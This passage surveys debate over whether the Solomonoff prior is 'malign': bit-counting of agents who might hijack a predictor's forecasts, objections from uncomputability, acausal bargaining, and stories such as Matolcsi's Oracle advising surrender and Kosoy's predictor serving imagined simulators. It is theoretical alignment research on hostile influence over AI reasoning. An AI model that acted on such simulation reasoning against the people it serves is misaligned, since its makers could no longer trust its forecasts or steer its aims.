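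Christiano also questioned the last two lines, which together come to 20 bits and so imply that only one civilisation in a million would try to deceive a predictor. He found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible, and saw no reason to separate the two decisions, since agents who imitate important strings presumably do so because they want influence. Cohen had separated them because he thought some agents would imitate the strings only to survive, believing that a wrong bit would end their simulation. His 5 bits mean that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output would have this motive. If the search looks for a pattern that hardly ever occurs unless somebody is trying to influence the prior, it can avoid many of the bits otherwise needed to find agents who want to influence it.

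Cohen agreed that a search for beacons would be considerably shorter than his first three lines. But he pointed out that the program would also need a rule for turning a physical pattern into bits and, since different civilisations may build different beacons, a rule for combining them or choosing between them. He also doubted that beacons are much easier to define than important predictions, because the worlds where important predictions occur are probably also worlds with agents. He tentatively guessed that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

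### Which universal machine the predictor uses

The predictor's choice of universal machine may give the agents one more advantage over a direct program. Christiano imagines a civilisation that finds a Turing machine with 22 states can describe its whole physics. Its members also know, from simulating other civilisations, that perhaps one in a million bases its universal prior on something equivalent to Turing machines. Their world has a high weight in those priors and hardly any in most others. If they target only the predictors who use such a prior, they save $\log_2 10^6$, or about 20 bits.

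A direct program has no physics from which to determine the right machine. It could search for people who use any universal prior, but then it would have a million times as many targets and lose the same 20 bits. It could instead include a description of the right machine, but that description also takes bits.

The pseudonymous writer interstice called this the *lexical update* in a January 2020 post, which *Malign Prior Arguments* lists among the variations on Christiano's argument. The other part of the anthropic update, which restricts attention to important decisions, is the *importance update*. At first interstice thought that the lexical update would cancel out. Suppose that the agents' world is simple on machine V, and that the predictor uses V but has power over worlds that are simple on another machine, U. Agents from a V-simple world would naturally care about V-simple worlds. Getting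 them to care about U-simple worlds instead would take extra bits, which might cancel the bits saved by the update.

After Christiano commented, interstice redid the calculation and withdrew the objection. A direct program needs a description of V, to find the people who use it, and a description of U, to judge which of their decisions matter. The agents' program needs extra length to account for their interest in U-simple worlds, but it doesn't need a description of V, because the agents can work out from their own physics that V is the machine to target. Even before changing position, interstice thought the prior was probably malign, because it seemed hard to write a short program that defines important decisions.

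*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* roughly estimates both parts of the anthropic update. Xu isn't sure what share of predictors use a machine that favours a given civilisation, but suggests between one in a million and one in a billion, which makes the lexical update worth 20 to 30 bits. He conservatively guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which adds another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40. Only the lexical part helps against a direct program, because that program already aims at important decisions.

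These figures give the share of predictors the agents would target, but not the number of groups of agents for each important prediction. In a review published with Xu's post, the reviewer complains that nobody on either side has tried to count them, and wants to know how many worlds full of agents there are among programs of a given length, and how many users of the prior.

### Where the exchange ended

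Near the end, Cohen accepted Christiano's summary of his position, which was that a program that runs a world and picks an important decision from it is about as short as any program the agents could exploit, or shorter. The gap may be small enough for the rarity of the motive to matter, and the lexical update is small by comparison. Cohen had already been willing to grant the agents the right prior, because he thought a direct program could be built on the same prior without much complication.

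Christiano still thought the comparison favoured the agents overwhelmingly, but Cohen's last estimates suggest it is much closer. If a search for beacons is 15 bits shorter than his 30-bit direct program, and the agents' decisions take another 20 bits, the agents need 35 bits and are 5 bits behind. If the search is only 8 bits shorter, they are 12 bits behind, which means odds of about 4,000 to one against them. But if one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, their decisions take only 10 bits, and the 15-bit saving puts them 5 bits ahead. A lexical update of 20 bits would put them ahead in all these cases, unless Cohen's 30 bits already include a description of the predictor's machine.

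Neither Cohen nor Christiano wrote out a search for beacons or a search for important predictions, so the lengths of both are still guesses. The thread ends with Cohen asking why Christiano expects the first to be so much simpler than the second. By then, Christiano's main doubt was whether any advanced civilisation would want to influence the prior.

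## Whether the agents would try, and whether anyone would be listening

The agents gain nothing by controlling a forecast unless somebody acts on it. Vlad Mikulik doubted that anyone would use the universal prior in its true form. If the agents share that doubt, they have little reason to spend resources on beacons, though Mikulik supposed that in so large a space of programs a few would do so out of confusion. Their motive therefore depends on who might use the prior and how much those users could work out about the agents.

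### Goals that refer to the prior

Nobody can make forecasts by running every program, but someone could use the prior to define what an AI should aim at. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposed a definition that could use the prior. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what is good instead of telling it what is good. Christiano didn't think his proposal solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

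*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal in two steps. We make a mathematical model of one human brain, then specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the brain concludes. This is like defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is a definite number that nobody can calculate.

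In Christiano's version, H is the model of the brain, and its environment, T, is an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. H can use T to create colleagues or simulate whole societies, and the process eventually outputs a number that the AI tries to maximize. The people inside can also simulate the AI and make the number depend on how it behaves, which gives the AI a reason to behave as they want.

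The prior can enter through H. Nobody can write a working model of a brain by hand, so the definition uses recordings of a real brain and a brute-force search for a model that explains them. Countless programs reproduce any finite recording but differ in what they predict the brain would do next, so the search needs a rule for choosing among them. The obvious rule is to weight programs by length. One program might simulate the brain, while another might simulate a world whose inhabitants print the recording and then print answers that suit themselves. The centuries of reflection never take place, so no later recording could show that the second program is wrong. Christiano thought agents would choose to lie about this kind of decision, because the predictor never gets any feedback on it.

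The prior could also affect how the AI understands its own surroundings. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that presented the proposal on the forum LessWrong, Christiano was uneasy about an AI that reaches mathematical conclusions by assuming its environment is sampled from the universal distribution.

Other schemes have a similar structure. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" approach would make an AI want to follow the lead of hypothetical AIs elsewhere in the multiverse, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours. The AI would need to decide how much weight to give each hypothetical AI, and could use the universal prior to do so. Tamsin Leake's later scheme, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), defines a goal by how a person would have answered a different question. This requires locating the person's question and answer in a mathematically defined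 world, and QACI weights candidate worlds by simplicity.

In these schemes, an AI can try to satisfy whatever program X would output by reasoning about X, without running anything enormous. But a critic in the same discussion showed how that can fail. Suppose the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original, and specifies recovering them by brute force. The definition still picks out the same utility function, but an AI with limited computing power could no longer infer from it that H would disapprove of torture. Agents in the prior face the same limit, because they can influence such an AI only through what it can infer about them.

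### An objection from uncomputability

In 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked how the agents could find anyone to influence. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* recommends that they look for a universe whose inhabitants use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own world. But the agents live inside a program, so they can simulate only computable worlds. No algorithm computes the universal prior, so nobody in those worlds can calculate it, and any users the agents find there must be relying on an approximation. The agents affect the prior because their program is part of it, but nobody has shown that they affect the approximation.

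Nostalgebraist gives two reasons to doubt that they do. The first is that the agents would always be too late. Suppose that the approximation works by running programs, and that the agents' own world is one of them. When the agents simulate a user, the simulated user runs a copy of the agents' world, which eventually contains agents simulating a user, and so on. Every round also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies and other programs. If the agents begin at step $s$ of their world and need $k$ steps to advance the inner copy by one, they see the copy reach step $t$ at their own step

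$$s + kt > t$$

Suppose the agents start at step 10<sup>9</sup>, $k$ is a million, and the user reads their message at step 10<sup>12</sup>. Their simulation will reach that moment at about step 10<sup>18</sup>, long after their chance to write the message has passed.

The agents might reason ahead instead of waiting. Nostalgebraist accepts that they could guess that a channel used once will be used again. Choosing the message is harder, because they would have to forecast the user's world over a very long time to know what they wanted the user to believe.

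The second reason is speed. Anyone who needs an answer in finite time has to stop slow programs at some point, and a practical method would favour fast programs from the start. The program for the agents' world is short, but it must run through that world's history before the agents can do anything. If a user runs every program up to a certain length for 10<sup>30</sup> steps, and the agents need 10<sup>60</sup> steps to evolve and build a beacon, their message has no effect on the forecast. Nostalgebraist concludes that the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and that they have no influence over the faster methods they can reason about.

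Both reasons reflect a more general doubt about whether one item in a search can steer the whole search. If one program contains agents who can work out what all the other programs would lead the user to conclude, the user could ask those agents instead of running the search. The agents therefore need to understand the method well enough to control it with much less computation than running it requires.

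### Cheap reasoning about costly procedures

One reply is that such a difference is ordinary. Suppose a government asks ten experts for advice. One of them can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and can exploit the other nine experts' weaknesses, without building copies of the government and those experts. Someone objected that the other nine can make the same guesses, so no expert can predict the result by considering only their own plans. The answer was that the experts are then playing a game in which everyone moves at once, and some people are better at such games than others.

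Another participant imagined several people who each have different facts about a pyramid and want to know its volume. Anyone who is good at geometry and knows which *kinds* of facts the others have can tell who will find the exact volume and who will find only bounds. Nobody has to simulate another person's thinking, so there is no infinite regress. The example assumes that everyone is perfect at geometry, since predicting mistakes would require details of their minds. The participant acknowledged that the idea that agents in different worlds could predict each other this way is a guess.

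The user can also reason about Solomonoff induction instead of calculating it. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a reader points out that any robot built to use Solomonoff induction would need an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply. Another replies that one can reason about Solomonoff inductors. Physicists similarly accept theories that would take far too long to simulate in full, and still work out many of their consequences. Christiano had this sort of user in mind. An AI with a goal like the one he proposed in 2012 would be an example.

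This at least partly answers the objection about speed. A user who reasons correctly about a prior that ignores running time will conclude that short, slow programs have a lot of weight, even if the user could never run them. The agents also no longer need to watch a simulation of themselves. But the user now has to infer what message the agents would write, and the agents have to infer what the user will infer. If the user can work out only that some agents somewhere might want to influence it, that is too vague to change any particular forecast.

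### Whether the ideal case is a good guide

One can also reply by defending the use of an idealised theory. Agents who want to influence the prior would approximate it as well as they could, and we can assume they do a good job without knowing how. Similarly, computer scientists analyse a program's worst-case running time, then adjust for how real cases differ.

Nostalgebraist answered with a distinction from applied mathematics. Compare these two equations, where $\varepsilon$ is a very small number:

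$$x^2 = 1 + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero moves the first equation's two solutions only slightly, but it removes one of the second equation's solutions. The second equation's solutions are about 0.999 and −1,001 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, but its only solution is 1 when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Mathematicians call the second sort of problem *singular* because the simplified version differs in kind from every case it is meant to approximate. Nostalgebraist's example was the thin boundary layer of air around an aircraft wing. The layer takes up hardly any space, but we can't predict how the air and the wing affect each other if we leave it out.

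In the ideal version of the malign prior argument, the agents know the universal prior exactly, so the prior inside their world is the same as the one outside and we need to analyse only one. If they know it only approximately, the agents *inside their approximation* may need a rougher one, and the agents inside that a rougher one still. An error of a tenth of one per cent at each level could grow, over a thousand levels, to be as large as the quantity being estimated. Nostalgebraist says he has no idea whether the series converges, and that the ideal version hides the question. He adds that a single program probably can't approximate the prior as closely as we like. If we gave every program access to the exact prior, the resulting mixture of programs would no longer be the universal prior.

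His opponent agreed that this was the crux and thought, without much confidence, that the problem was probably not singular. A chess program has to model an opponent who is modelling the program, and so on. It can still play well if it treats the deeper moves as random, which suggests that rough models of the deeper levels are often good enough. But chess programmers can improve a rough model by playing more games, whereas the agents never learn whether they have influenced anyone.

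### Neth's dilemma

Approximation also weakens the case for using the prior. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that two common defences of Solomonoff's method are incompatible. Defenders say the arbitrary choice of universal machine isn't a problem because all versions of the prior eventually make the same forecasts. They also say that we can approximate the prior even though nobody can compute it.

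Different universal priors converge because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. They therefore assign probability zero to the same events, and a standard theorem says that such priors almost certainly converge as they are updated on the same data. Computable approximations can differ on which events have probability zero. Putnam's construction from the first section gives, for any computable prior $p$, a computable sequence $D$ whose next bit never has probability above 1/2 under $p$, so the whole infinite sequence has probability zero under $p$. Another approximation, $p'$, may well give $D$ a positive probability.

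If the data are $D$, the second prior's probability that the sequence will continue as $D$ approaches 1, while the first prior's stays at zero. The largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event therefore approaches 1, even though both are conditioned on the same bits. Neth cites a more general theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if $p'$ gives positive probability to something that $p$ rules out, then $p'$ must also give positive probability to this kind of growing disagreement.

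If we allowed only approximations that agree about what is impossible, they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, even though the method was supposed to be able to learn any computable pattern. Someone might say that the exact prior represents their real beliefs and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them, but Neth doubts that a person or an AI can hold beliefs that no physical process could represent or act on.

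Approximations remain useful despite the dilemma. A mixture of all forecasting methods that answer within a time limit does nearly as well as any one of them, by the same argument from dominance. But the user has to choose the limit and the method of approximation, and no theorem guarantees that those choices will stop mattering with enough data. The agents can't influence everyone who claims to approximate the prior, so they would have to concentrate on users whose approximation gives slow worlds some weight, as they already concentrate on users with a favourable universal machine.

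### Influence without a signal

If the user only reasons about the agents' world and never runs it, the agents' actions can't cause the user to believe anything. The agents can influence the user only *acausally*, through the user's reasoning about what they would do. The user concludes that agents of a certain kind would build beacons, and the agents build them because they expect the user to reach that conclusion.

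Many decision theorists would say that the agents have no reason to try. According to *causal decision theory*, you should choose an action for what it would cause, and a beacon in one world has no effect on another. Under updateless decision theory, which Dai adopted after giving up UDASSA, the agents could have a reason. If someone elsewhere correctly works out what the agents will choose, their choice determines what that person finds, much as the rules of arithmetic determine what two strangers get when they do the same sum.

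Christiano agrees that the argument depends on this. The agents have a reason to act only if what they do correlates closely enough with what the user concludes about them. If only one civilisation in a thousand accepts acausal reasons, the argument loses another 10 bits, and if none does, it fails. He expected this to be many people's main point of disagreement. Cohen tentatively guessed that a search for beacons and a search for important predictions differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits. If he was right, 10 bits would matter.

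The correlation also depends on how much detail the user can work out. If the user can conclude only that civilisations of a certain type sometimes build beacons, one civilisation's choice makes no difference to the user's estimate. Nostalgebraist compares this to raising your hand in front of somebody who is thinking about people in general and never looks at you.

Christiano thinks the argument is strongest if the AI using the prior checks what the agents would do. An AI investigating the prior might simulate the early history of some civilisations, or a few individuals, to see whether they commit to building beacons later, without simulating the billions of years in which they carry out the plan. Because the AI really runs the early part, a commitment made there causally affects what the AI believes, so even agents who follow causal decision theory have a reason to make one. This works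 only if the AI is curious enough to look for such commitments and still willing to trust the forecasts of agents who make them. One participant in the 2024 discussion argued that a predictor with a good decision theory would refuse to respond to attempts at manipulation, and that agents who foresaw this would never try. But the predictor would have to recognise such attempts, and nobody has written down an exact rule for doing that.

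### Reflective oracles

To study mutual reasoning exactly, Christiano and others developed the *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. You give it a probability $p$ and a program that tosses coins and prints 0 or 1, and it tells you whether the program's probability of printing 1 is above or below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. This exception avoids paradoxes. For example, a program might ask whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer suggests. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is the case where random answers are allowed. A world with such an oracle can therefore contain agents and predictors that reason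 about each other without contradiction.

Consistency doesn't ensure that the agents can send a message. In the example, the oracle's answer is pure noise, and a sceptic in the 2024 discussion suspected that messages sent through the prior would be noise too. If the agents instead do whatever the oracle predicts, many different predictions would come true, and nothing determines which one the oracle makes. Another participant replied that even a partial restriction can carry information. If there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible actions and only two are consistent with the oracle's answers, someone who knows which two has learned 99 bits about the action. The sceptic granted that in many games, knowing which outcomes are consistent narrows down what players will do. Both thought the question needed a proper mathematical model, which nobody in the discussion had.

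### The price of the attempt

Even agents who accept all this need enough computing power to act on it. In Christiano's story they spend a billion billion years studying how civilisations come to use priors, and he calls this a tiny fraction of their energies. The most direct way to learn which strings matter is to simulate worlds at random and keep those in which somebody bases an important decision on the prior. If one world in 2<sup>40</sup> qualifies, the agents must simulate about a trillion worlds to find each example. Christiano thinks this would probably take too much computing, and that they would have to rely on theory instead. A rough theory would reduce their lead. If their estimate gives our camera's record a thousandth of the probability it should have, they lose 10 bits.

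He also suggests why they might think it worthwhile. Suppose they discover that a very small Turing machine can describe their whole physics. They might find that odd, because Turing machines seem to them a product of how some civilisations happen to develop computer science. They could take it as a clue that they exist in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior, whose world matters more than theirs, and a minor curiosity would become a serious question. But this is speculation about the psychology of beings we know nothing about, and an equally intelligent civilisation might not care.

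*Malign Prior Arguments* lists a June 2018 post by the pseudonymous writer X4vier, *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*. "Weak" is a fair word for the objection that trying to influence the prior would take too many resources. Fewer agents would be likely to try, but each halving of their number lowers their combined weight in the prior by only one bit.

### Rivals and bargains

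The agents would also have competitors with other aims. Opposing groups can cancel each other out without giving the intended model control of the forecast. Suppose one group wants the forecast to be a 1, another wants a 0, and each has 2<sup>20</sup> times the weight of the intended model. The forecast is then almost exactly fifty-fifty, whatever the truth is, and the intended model contributes less than one part in two million. If one group's program is instead three bits shorter than the other's, that group has eight times the weight, and the forecast is about 89 per cent in its favour.

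Honest competitors are more useful to the predictor. Cohen estimates that 31 out of 32 civilisations that copy important strings would do so only to survive, and would never lie. If all 32 had equal weight, the honest ones would give the true continuation a probability of about 97 per cent, even without the intended model. The forecast would then usually be right, although agents would still be making it.

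If the competition is mainly among agents, they have a reason to stop wasting resources on it. Christiano expects that they would probably strike bargains early in their history and then use only enough resources to outweigh everything else. Suppose two groups each value complete control of a decision at 10. If they fight for it, each has an even chance of winning and uses up resources it values at 3, so each can expect a net value of 2. If they can instead reach a compromise that each values at 6, using resources each values at 1, both get a net value of 5.

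The groups live in separate worlds and can't talk to each other, so they would have to reach the agreement by reasoning. If each simulated the other, the simulations would be nested without end. *Acausal normalcy* points out that written arguments avoid this problem, and mentions a result called Payor's lemma. Let $x$ be the statement that both groups keep the bargain, and write $\Box x$ for "$x$ is provable". Each group adopts the policy of keeping the bargain if it can prove that $\Box x$ implies $x$. Together the policies guarantee

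$$\Box(\Box x \to x) \to x$$

The statement $x$ trivially implies $\Box x \to x$. So if $x$ is provable, then $\Box x \to x$ is provable too, and $x$ follows from the policies. This argument proves that $\Box x$ implies $x$, which meets the condition in the policies, so both groups keep the bargain without having to simulate each other. But each group has to know the other's policy, and groups that never meet can only guess at it. They would also have to settle on the same bargain out of the many possible ones.

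Nostalgebraist argued that similar reasoning might lead the agents to leave the prior alone. Suppose that everyone who uses the prior lives inside some program, as the agents do, and uses the prior to work out which one. By writing false messages, the agents would use their own resources to help create a world in which such messages mislead beings like themselves. If they expect others to reason as they do, they should all prefer that nobody manipulates the prior, so that everyone can safely rely on it.

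The participant he was answering agreed that widespread manipulation might never start, but at first he thought this was because sensible designers would know about the danger and wouldn't build anything that relied on the prior without checking. He later accepted that mutual trust was also possible. Neither outcome protects a naive user. If some worlds produce powerful agents that rely on the prior and never consider who might be trying to influence them, manipulating those agents is still worthwhile, because they won't do the same in return.

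## Whether the fault lies in the prior or in the predictor's view of itself

Agents can reproduce a predictor's record by simulating the predictor and everything it observes. The program that contains those agents is then in effect the hypothesis that the predictor is inside their simulation. If the universal prior gives this hypothesis nearly all the weight, the predictor will believe it. Cole Wyeth used to think that this couldn't count as an attack. He reasoned that if the right way of weighing hypotheses implies that you are probably in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then you should expect them to interfere, and doing so doesn't mean you have been tricked.

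### The same argument without the universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Christiano's argument depends little on the prior. He makes the case without it, using a story about an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with an alien civilisation. The humans ask the Oracle how likely it is that in ten years their President will approve of how they handled the crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in. By any normal calculation the humans would win the war, and the aliens' demands are costly and unjust, so approval should be more likely if they go to war.

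But the Oracle also considers that it might be in a simulation. A short simulation that contains only an Oracle and its observations takes little compute. If some civilisations run such simulations of pivotal decisions, there could be millions of simulated crises for every real one, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. A natural reason to run one is to influence real Oracles, which can't tell that they are real. In the story, human values are unusual among civilisations and the aliens' values are more common, so the Oracle infers that the simulators probably side with the aliens. It expects them to show it an approving President if it recommends giving in and a disapproving one if it recommends war. The Oracle reports these predictions, and the humans hand over their territory.

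Matolcsi's simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, so the argument doesn't depend on whether tiny Turing machines can produce agents or whether those agents can find the right output channel. The Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about who else exists and doesn't have to calculate the universal prior.

The prior returns if the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and "most Oracles are simulated" has no meaning until someone says how much each one counts. Weighting them by description length is one way to do that. In Matolcsi's story the simulators win by numbers, whereas in Christiano's argument they might run a single simulation, as long as it is in an easily described place in a simple universe. Matolcsi finds this way of weighting moments very odd. A friend who accepts it once told him that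 humanity must have greatly benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, since that made us easier to point to. (A commenter replied that the record isn't ours, because some cosmic rays have at least 100,000 times the energy of particles in the largest collider.)

The simpler argument also has a weak point. If the agents gain no advantage from a short description, their simulations have to outnumber the real cases, and we know nothing about how many simulations advanced civilisations run. Suppose each civilisation faces one real crisis, and one civilisation in a billion runs a million simulations of such crises. Real Oracles then outnumber simulated ones by a thousand to one. Wyeth, still a sceptic at the time, commented that Matolcsi had generalised the argument correctly, and that this showed the original had never rested on reliable calculations.

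### Probabilities and stakes

Matolcsi doesn't think the Oracle in his story makes a mistake about its own situation. Part of what went wrong is that its probabilities were useless to the humans. He imagines a poor farmer whose land now belongs to the aliens. The farmer objects that nobody who merely wanted to influence an Oracle would simulate his life in such detail, so he is more likely to be in the real world, or in a full simulation with some other purpose. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Both reason well from what they can observe, but they reach opposite conclusions.

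He considers the other error more serious. The humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for each real one, and that all of them will give the same answer. Suppose also that the real decision affects a trillion times as much as a simulated one, because a simulation ends soon and contains few people. Relative to all the simulated decisions combined, the real one then matters

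$$\frac{1 \times 10^{12}}{10^6 \times 1} = 10^6$$

times as much. Anyone who cares about the total consequences should therefore act as if the crisis were real, even if it probably isn't. Matolcsi applies this to himself. He gives a decent chance to seeing a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes writing, since simulators might be interested in people who write about simulations. But he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the money would be worthless if the simulation then ended.

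One commenter objected that the Oracle could never infer what the simulators want. Almost any goal gives its owner a reason to gain influence, so the existence of simulators is no evidence for one goal over another. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence with plenty of computing power could learn at least something about which values are common, and that this would be enough. If 51 per cent of the simulators favoured the aliens and real Oracles made up only a millionth of the total, the small majority would decide which option got the higher probability. He added that all simulators would like us to give power to an AI that works out how their values are distributed and then serves those values.

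Another commenter blamed the Oracle's design. If its goal were to give its makers accurate answers in the real world, rather than to be accurate wherever it was, it could ignore its performance in simulations. This has much the same effect as asking for expected values. However, the designers would need to define "the real world" for a machine that has only its observations, and they couldn't do that by referring to anything it can observe.

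### Steiner's case that it hardly matters

*Malign Prior Arguments* also lists a post from August 2022 in which Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but denies that this is a big deal. At first Steiner doubted that it was particularly malign, because simple worlds seemed far too rare for their inhabitants to influence all the complicated ones. There are fewer than 2<sup>51</sup> programs of 50 bits or less, but there could be around 2<sup>500</sup> worlds that take 500 bits to describe. If the complicated worlds were divided equally among the simple ones, the agents in each simple world would have about 2<sup>449</sup> targets.

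He then roughly estimated the lengths of the competing programs and changed his mind. The agents don't have to cover every complicated world, because they can target only those where somebody uses the prior to make an important decision. Steiner was about 85 per cent confident in his conclusion. His main doubt was that someone might find a clever way to write the laws of physics around an observer, which would make the intended model shorter.

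A commenter on Matolcsi's post used Steiner's comparison to argue that the effect would shrink greatly if the predictor could be copied without limit. Each copy gives an extraction rule another place to read the same record. If the rule used plain coordinates, a trillion copies would save the intended model about 40 bits, which matches the upper end of Xu's estimate for the whole anthropic update. The copies would work like the agents' beacons, except that the predictor's owners would build them.

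Several people who defend the argument doubt that it matters much in practice. Matolcsi thinks it probably won't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, and Christiano calls it unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argues that a predictor in this position is much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, and that if it can run minds cleverer than itself, it is using its computing power poorly and should fix that anyway. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, answered that the predictor can reason about the agents without running them, which need not waste computing power.

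### Why a Cartesian predictor believes in simulators

Kosoy thinks the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that meets three conditions, whether or not it uses the universal prior. The AI must prefer simple explanations. It must be a *Cartesian predictor*, meaning its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations. It must also reason well enough to estimate which civilisations exist across possible universes and what they want, a subject Kosoy calls *metacosmology*.

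She illustrates this with a story. You wake up in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards tell you they have worked for thirty years on a spell to summon you, because monsters are about to break into their world. You feel a strong desire to help whoever summoned you, and you soon see that saving the world will be easy. But you keep wondering why you are the summoned being and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. You find a possible answer in metacosmology. Many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate this world from your point of view, so that you would conclude they were simulating you. You decide that they are your real summoners, and you set out to do what they want.

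The simulation hypothesis explained only why you were in such a special position, not the laws of the wizards' world, which were already simple. For a Cartesian predictor, that explanation can be worth many bits, because each hypothesis needs an extraction rule that connects its world to the predictor's observations. A comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), a post by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, compares a computer with a clump of dust in outer space. Specifying how the computer's observations connect to the world is about as hard as doing the same for the dust, so the ordinary hypothesis has to treat it as a brute fact that the observations come from the computer. The simulation hypothesis explains that fact if the simulators chose the computer because it makes important decisions.

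The simulators can also use beacons. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the simulators might write the computer's observations in their universe's equivalent of electron spins, which are far easier to describe than the pixels of a camera. Suppose the laws of our universe take 150 bits and the rule for reading the camera takes 250. Suppose the simulators' laws take 200 bits, the rule for reading their message takes 50, and their choice of our camera among all their targets takes another 50. The simulation hypothesis is then 100 bits shorter, so the AI is practically certain of it, with odds of about 10<sup>30</sup> to one.

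Cartesian predictors can also go wrong without any simulators. Imagine someone throws a towel over the AI's camera. A physicist would dismiss the idea that the laws of nature change whenever this camera goes dark, because in physical terms such a law would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe. But in terms of the AI's observations, "all pixels are black" is a very short condition. If it adds 20 bits to a hypothesis, the AI gives the strange law about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. No observation can reduce that ratio until the camera first goes dark.

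Kosoy would change the second of the three conditions. Any powerful reasoner needs a preference for simple explanations, and relying on an AI to be too weak for metacosmology is dangerous because the protection would fail as the AI improved.

One critic doubted that a clever AI would fall for the argument, since he couldn't imagine being 95 per cent sure of any conclusion of this kind. Kosoy replied that nobody knows metacosmology yet, and that the critic might feel differently if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. The critic also suggested training the AI to dislike rethinking its whole worldview on such grounds, and to stop and ask whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped for every tiny conflict would always be stopped. If it tolerated small doubts, it would act on the hostile hypothesis without asking, because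 it would consider the true one astronomically unlikely and so have hardly any doubt.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* sets out the competing hypotheses as two worlds. In *Predictoria*, someone makes decisions with the universal prior. *Adversaria* is a simple world whose inhabitants simulate decision-makers elsewhere and interfere just after important decisions. Wei Dai had already compared such worlds in a reply to an earlier post by Wyeth. Dai assumes that both follow the same deterministic laws $P$ but have different starting states, $S_P$ and $S_A$. Adversaria builds full-scale replicas of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The lengths of the two programs are then

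$$\text{real:} \quad K(P) + K(S_P \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet} \mid \ldots)$$

$$\text{simulated:} \quad K(P) + K(S_A \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the replica} \mid \ldots)$$

The laws cancel in the comparison, and the simulators' technology and motives add no bits because they develop from the starting state. If the starting states and the pointers are about equally long, each replica has roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria, so a trillion replicas together have a lead of 40 bits. If only one civilisation in a thousand becomes like Adversaria, the lead is still 30 bits.

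Wyeth holds that running a trillion simulations doesn't give Adversaria a trillion times the weight it would get from running one. As with duplicates under UDASSA, this claim is true if the shortest extraction rule first identifies the type of simulation and then chooses one, but not if it gives the simulation's coordinates.

Wyeth at first rejected the whole argument because Adversaria also has to specify which planet to simulate, so it seemed to need the same pointer in addition to its own laws. He changed his mind after several conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. The agents in Adversaria care only about decision-makers, which already determines most of the pointer. A program for the real world has to specify that the observations come from a robot's sensors rather than, say, the inside of a star. Solomonoff induction doesn't favor the sensors in advance, although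 anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it.

Wyeth compares the result to an argument for believing in God. You were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being created the universe and wanted you to exist, in which case you should find out what he wants and do it. Wyeth used to believe that Occam's razor protected Solomonoff induction from this kind of reasoning. He now thinks that a predictor that is surprised to find itself inside a robot might give the argument more weight than we do.

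He also gives a reason why Adversaria's lead can't be very large. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so anyone who has its laws needs few extra bits to define intelligence. A program for the real world could include Adversaria's laws just for that definition, then use the definition to find the predictor. Suppose the laws take 150 bits and the rest of the definition takes 20. The real-world program then needs Predictoria's laws plus these 170 bits, while the simulators' program needs Adversaria's 150 bits plus enough to pick out Predictoria's laws. If everything else is equal, Adversaria leads by 20 bits, however long Adversaria's laws are.

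Some of Wyeth's other obstacles concern time and computing power. Intelligent life probably has to evolve fairly early in Adversaria, because a pointer to a very late simulation might need too many bits, as Abram Demski noticed. A rule could start when intelligence appears instead of on a set date, but a program that can define intelligence can find the real predictor directly, without Adversaria. The simulators also need enough computing power to include Predictoria among their targets, and far more if its laws are complicated. If Predictoria isn't computable, they can't simulate it.

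The other obstacles concern what each side can know and want. Adversaria's inhabitants must care greatly about acausal influence, which Wyeth suspects may be a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with similar worlds, although none of them can calculate the universal prior. The predictor has to reason about all of these worlds well enough to know what their inhabitants want. One participant in the discussion argued that any prior that gives too much weight to some civilisation's world gives that civilisation a reason to exploit the error, so the universal prior isn't special. Wyeth agreed that other priors could have the problem, but expected most of the same obstacles to protect them.

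### Learning from interventions that never come

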